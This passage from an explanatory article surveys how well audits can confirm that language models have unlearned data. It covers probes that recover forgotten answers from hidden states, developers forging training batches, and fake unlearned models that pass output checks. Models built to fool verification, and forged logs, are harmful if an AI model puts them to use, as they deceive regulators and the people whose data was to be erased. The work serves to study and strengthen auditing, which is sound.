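| GradDiff | 22.5 | 53.4 | 93.2 | 73.2 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 26.8 | 45.3 |

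GradDiff raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. NPO treats the answers to be forgotten as responses to avoid, and SAM is a version of NPO meant to withstand further training. PARS is the researchers' own method.

After unlearning with NPO and SAM, the models were almost unable to continue the articles, but they kept about two thirds of their original score on questions about them. An auditor who checked only for copied text would have missed this remaining knowledge. Kang and colleagues note that scores based on matching words can also miss facts that a model restates in different words.

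Sampling 64 answers to each question revealed far more than sampling one. On a second benchmark, made of biographies of invented authors, a method called RMU lowered the single-answer score from 26.7 to 17.4 but raised the 64-answer score from 84.3 to 96.7. An auditor who sampled only one answer per question would have concluded that RMU had helped, when the 64-answer score suggested it had made things worse.

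Sixty-four attempts also give a model many chances to guess. The researchers' main comparisons don't include a model retrained without the articles, so it isn't clear how much of a score of 80 comes from stored knowledge. Lucky guesses could explain much of a model's success on a question about a year, but they are very unlikely to produce seven unpredictable digits.

The last two columns show the unlearned models' scores after brief training on a small part of the forget set. Knowledge that returns quickly was probably still there in some form. NPO's score for continuing the articles rose from 0.3 back to 41.5, and SAM's did almost the same, although SAM is supposed to prevent such a recovery.

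Part of that return must be new learning from the further training, however, because GradDiff's model ended at 73.2, well above the 56.3 it had scored before any unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem in their biology experiment by training on ordinary Wikipedia text and including models that had never seen the removed material.

### Answers left in the hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues also looked for the forgotten content in the model's hidden states, which are its activations at each layer. They begin with a mathematical reason to expect it there. The last layer of a language model turns the hidden state into a score v for each token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities:

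P(token i) = e^(v_i) ÷ (e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + … + e^(v_n))

Adding the same constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. A pattern in the hidden state that only raises all the scores equally could therefore carry Ana's number without affecting the output. The researchers prove that the information the output reveals can fall to zero while the hidden state keeps any amount of information.

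The proof shows only that this can happen. To test whether it does, they attached a second output layer, called a probe, to each layer of an unlearned model. They trained each probe on 80% of the forgotten questions and answers, then tested it on the other 20%. On all three benchmarks, the probes recovered substantial amounts of content that the models no longer gave in their answers.

One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. The correct answer is 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SAM and another method answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes at layer 28, a few layers before the output, gave 2005 for all three. PARS trains the model to defeat such probes, and the probe on the PARS model produced an irrelevant phrase about Silicon Valley.

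A probe trained on most of the forget set may itself have learned some of the content. Questions about the same author or article overlap, so it might learn from one what it needs to answer another. The main results don't include the natural control, which would be the same probe on a model that never saw the articles. The stag party example is still hard to explain this way, since a probe alone would be unlikely to pick 2005 for all three models.

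The choice of probe also affects the result. Earlier researchers had tested RMU with simple probes that only chose between multiple-choice answers, and had found little content left. Probes that could write out an answer found much more. Finding nothing with one probe is therefore some evidence that the content is gone, but a better probe may still find it. PARS has so far withstood only the probes and attacks that its own developers tried, and its model still scored 80.6 over 64 answers.

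### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even a perfect tool for reading weights could not prove that a developer had unlearned a record, because training can produce the same weights with or without that record.

Their argument starts from how training works. Each step takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average. Suppose a batch contains the tennis club's page, which would raise a given weight by 4, and another page, which would raise it by 2. The step raises the weight by 3. A batch of two different pages that would raise it by 5 and 1 would also raise it by 3. If a developer can find such a substitute for every step that used the club's page, then training without the page could have produced the same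 weights.

The developer has then unlearned the page by doing nothing, if unlearning requires only that the weights could have come from training without the page. Thudi and colleagues call such a substitution forging. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes forging in which the substitutes come from the same dataset with only the one record removed.

A training log doesn't solve the problem by itself. It lists the batch used at each step and includes weights saved along the way. An inspector repeats the steps and accepts each one if the result is close enough to the saved weights, allowing for small rounding differences between hardware. Faking a whole log from nothing would be very hard, but the developer has the real one and needs to replace only the batches that included the club's page.

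How practical forgery is depends on how close a match the inspector requires. Thudi and colleagues found workable substitutes for standard models and datasets, but left open how strict an inspector should be. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, data that closely imitate a given example's effect are extremely rare, and concludes that inspectors could in principle detect false claims. A stricter inspector would therefore catch many forgeries that a lenient one would accept. Neither result comes from a model anywhere near the size of a commercial chatbot.

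The argument is about where the weights came from, so it doesn't prevent anyone from testing what they contain. If the model completes the club's line with Ana's number, the weights contain her number, however clean the log looks. A developer can also honestly retrain without the club's page and still end up with a model that contains the number, because it was on the tournament page too. A regulator who wants to know whether the developer obeyed an erasure order needs evidence about the process, while Ana mostly cares whether the model still contains her number.

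### What an observer can miss when the deletion is real

Auditors using the checks described so far can mistake hidden content for deleted content. They may also fail to recognise a real deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this second error in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*. They always deleted data by retraining without them, the one method certain to work, so any deletion that an evaluator missed was the evaluator's error.

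Researchers trained 502 image models and tried to detect deletions of single pictures. Many deletions went undetected in the models' predictions. For 7.8% of the pictures in one analysis, the deletion showed up only in parts of the activations that the final layer doesn't use, and for some others it didn't show up anywhere they looked.

They also proved a limit. Take n records, any one of which somebody might ask to have removed. An evaluator measures d features of the model before and after each deletion, and computes a score for each record as a weighted sum of these features. The score for Ana's record should be high when the developer deletes her record and low when it deletes someone else's. Let ρ be the highest permitted score for a wrong deletion, divided by the lowest permitted score for the right one. Then

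d ≥ n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ²)

With a million records, the evaluator needs at least 100 features when ρ = 0.1, about 9,900 when ρ = 0.01, and a million when ρ = 0, which makes the score perfectly selective.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator uses the same features for every record and that each score is a weighted sum of them, although the features themselves can be complicated functions of the activations. The limit doesn't apply to an auditor who designs a separate test for Ana's number. Large models also have thousands of activations in each layer, so 100 features is a modest requirement, though having enough features doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. The theorem rules out a general-purpose audit that works for every possible request with too few features, but it doesn't rule out a good audit of one request.

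Requests that cover several records cause a subtler problem. If Ana's number was on two pages, the developer might delete only one. To an evaluator that uses weighted sums, deleting both can look like the average of two partial deletions, each of which removed one of Ana's pages and something unrelated. The complete deletion then can't score higher than both partial ones. In a toy example with 16 records, the researchers set ρ at 0.25 and tested all 120 pairs. Every pair passed when they compared its deletion only with deletions of unrelated records, but none passed once they included partial deletions.

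How an evaluator analyses its observations can matter as much as how many it has. In another toy task, a model generated coloured shapes, and the researchers deleted one combination, such as the red circle. They detected all 256 deletions by counting the combinations in the model's outputs, but none reliably by counting colours and shapes separately in the same outputs. Most of the experiments used toy data or images. A few used language models of up to 3 billion parameters that had learned invented facts, and there too the researchers detected more deletions when they expanded the activations into a larger set of features.

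### Fake deletions

Auditors also have to allow for providers that cheat. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built models that gave the outputs expected after unlearning but kept the internal processing that had learned the data. Three output-based checks accepted about 97% of these fakes. A check that compared the activations of the original and submitted models, looking for changes specific to the forget set, rejected more than 99%.

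The researchers tested only image classifiers, including some built on the transformer design that language models also use, and left generative models to future work. The first half of the result very likely carries over to language models, because a chatbot with an output filter is such a fake. It is unknown whether comparing activations would catch nearly all fakes among them. The method also requires the original model and a trustworthy way to run both it and the supposedly unlearned model, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Gemini.

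Even for image classifiers, passing the check doesn't mean that all the data are gone. When Zhou and colleagues removed only 75% of the images in a request, the check still accepted the removal as complete in 84% of cases where the request covered a whole category, and in 65% where it covered individual pictures. The check tests whether the activations have changed in a suitable way, which may not show that a language model's content is gone. Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered answers from language models even though unlearning had changed their weights.

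### Building in the evidence

Tiwary and colleagues propose that the developer should design unlearning so that it leaves evidence. Their measure compares the original model with the unlearned one on the same answer:

gap = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token) in the original model − log P(token) in the unlearned model]

If unlearning works as intended, the gap should be large for the forget set and close to zero for the retain set. The researchers scored how well the gap separates the two sets with AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested combined a clear gap with good forgetting, good performance on other data and resistance to outsiders who try to find out what was removed.

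The first of the remedy's two parts is extra training that pushes the gap for the forget set towards at least 6 where it is too small. A gap of 6 makes each token of the forgotten answer about 400 times less likely on average, since e^6 ≈ 403. On the news articles, the full method raised the average AUROC from 0.85 to 0.99.

The second part hides the gap from users, who could otherwise use it to work out what had been removed. The original model drafts each reply, and the unlearned model serves in effect as an output filter. If the unlearned model assigns a draft a much lower probability than the original does, the software rejects the draft and tries again with the rejected words suppressed. Ana would thus get evidence about a model that has unlearned her number, but her answers would still come from the original model, so the developer has to keep the weights she wanted changed.

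The gap would be useful evidence if the developer released the unlearned model and destroyed the original, but it would still have weaknesses. The developer computes the gap, so Ana has to trust the developer or an inspector with access to both models. The extra training also targets the number that the audit reports, so a high score is partly a result of training for the test. And a low probability for one answer describes only the model's output, so a probe or a different prompt might still find the content.

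Another proposal is to define unlearning without comparison to a retrained model, which nobody has. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* calls definitions that rely on this comparison "generally not auditable" and replaces them with a statistical condition that an auditor can test, though the test checks only the model's outputs.

Thudi and colleagues recommend that developers prove they carried out a suitable unlearning procedure, for example by verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a program ran as claimed. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops this idea into a system of cryptographic proofs that defends against two known ways of forging batches. Forging is generally much harder if a developer has to commit to its data and the order of its batches before training starts, because it can't pick convenient substitutes when a request arrives. For hidden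 backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues similarly advise checking the training along with its random numbers.

Such records can't help with models whose developers kept none during training. Repeating every step of a large model's training would also cost about as much as the original training, though an inspector could check a random sample of steps and accept some risk of missing a forged one. If the records pass inspection, they can show that the developer retrained without the tennis club's page. The model may still have learned the number from another page, and to find out, someone would have to give it the club's line and see what it writes next.
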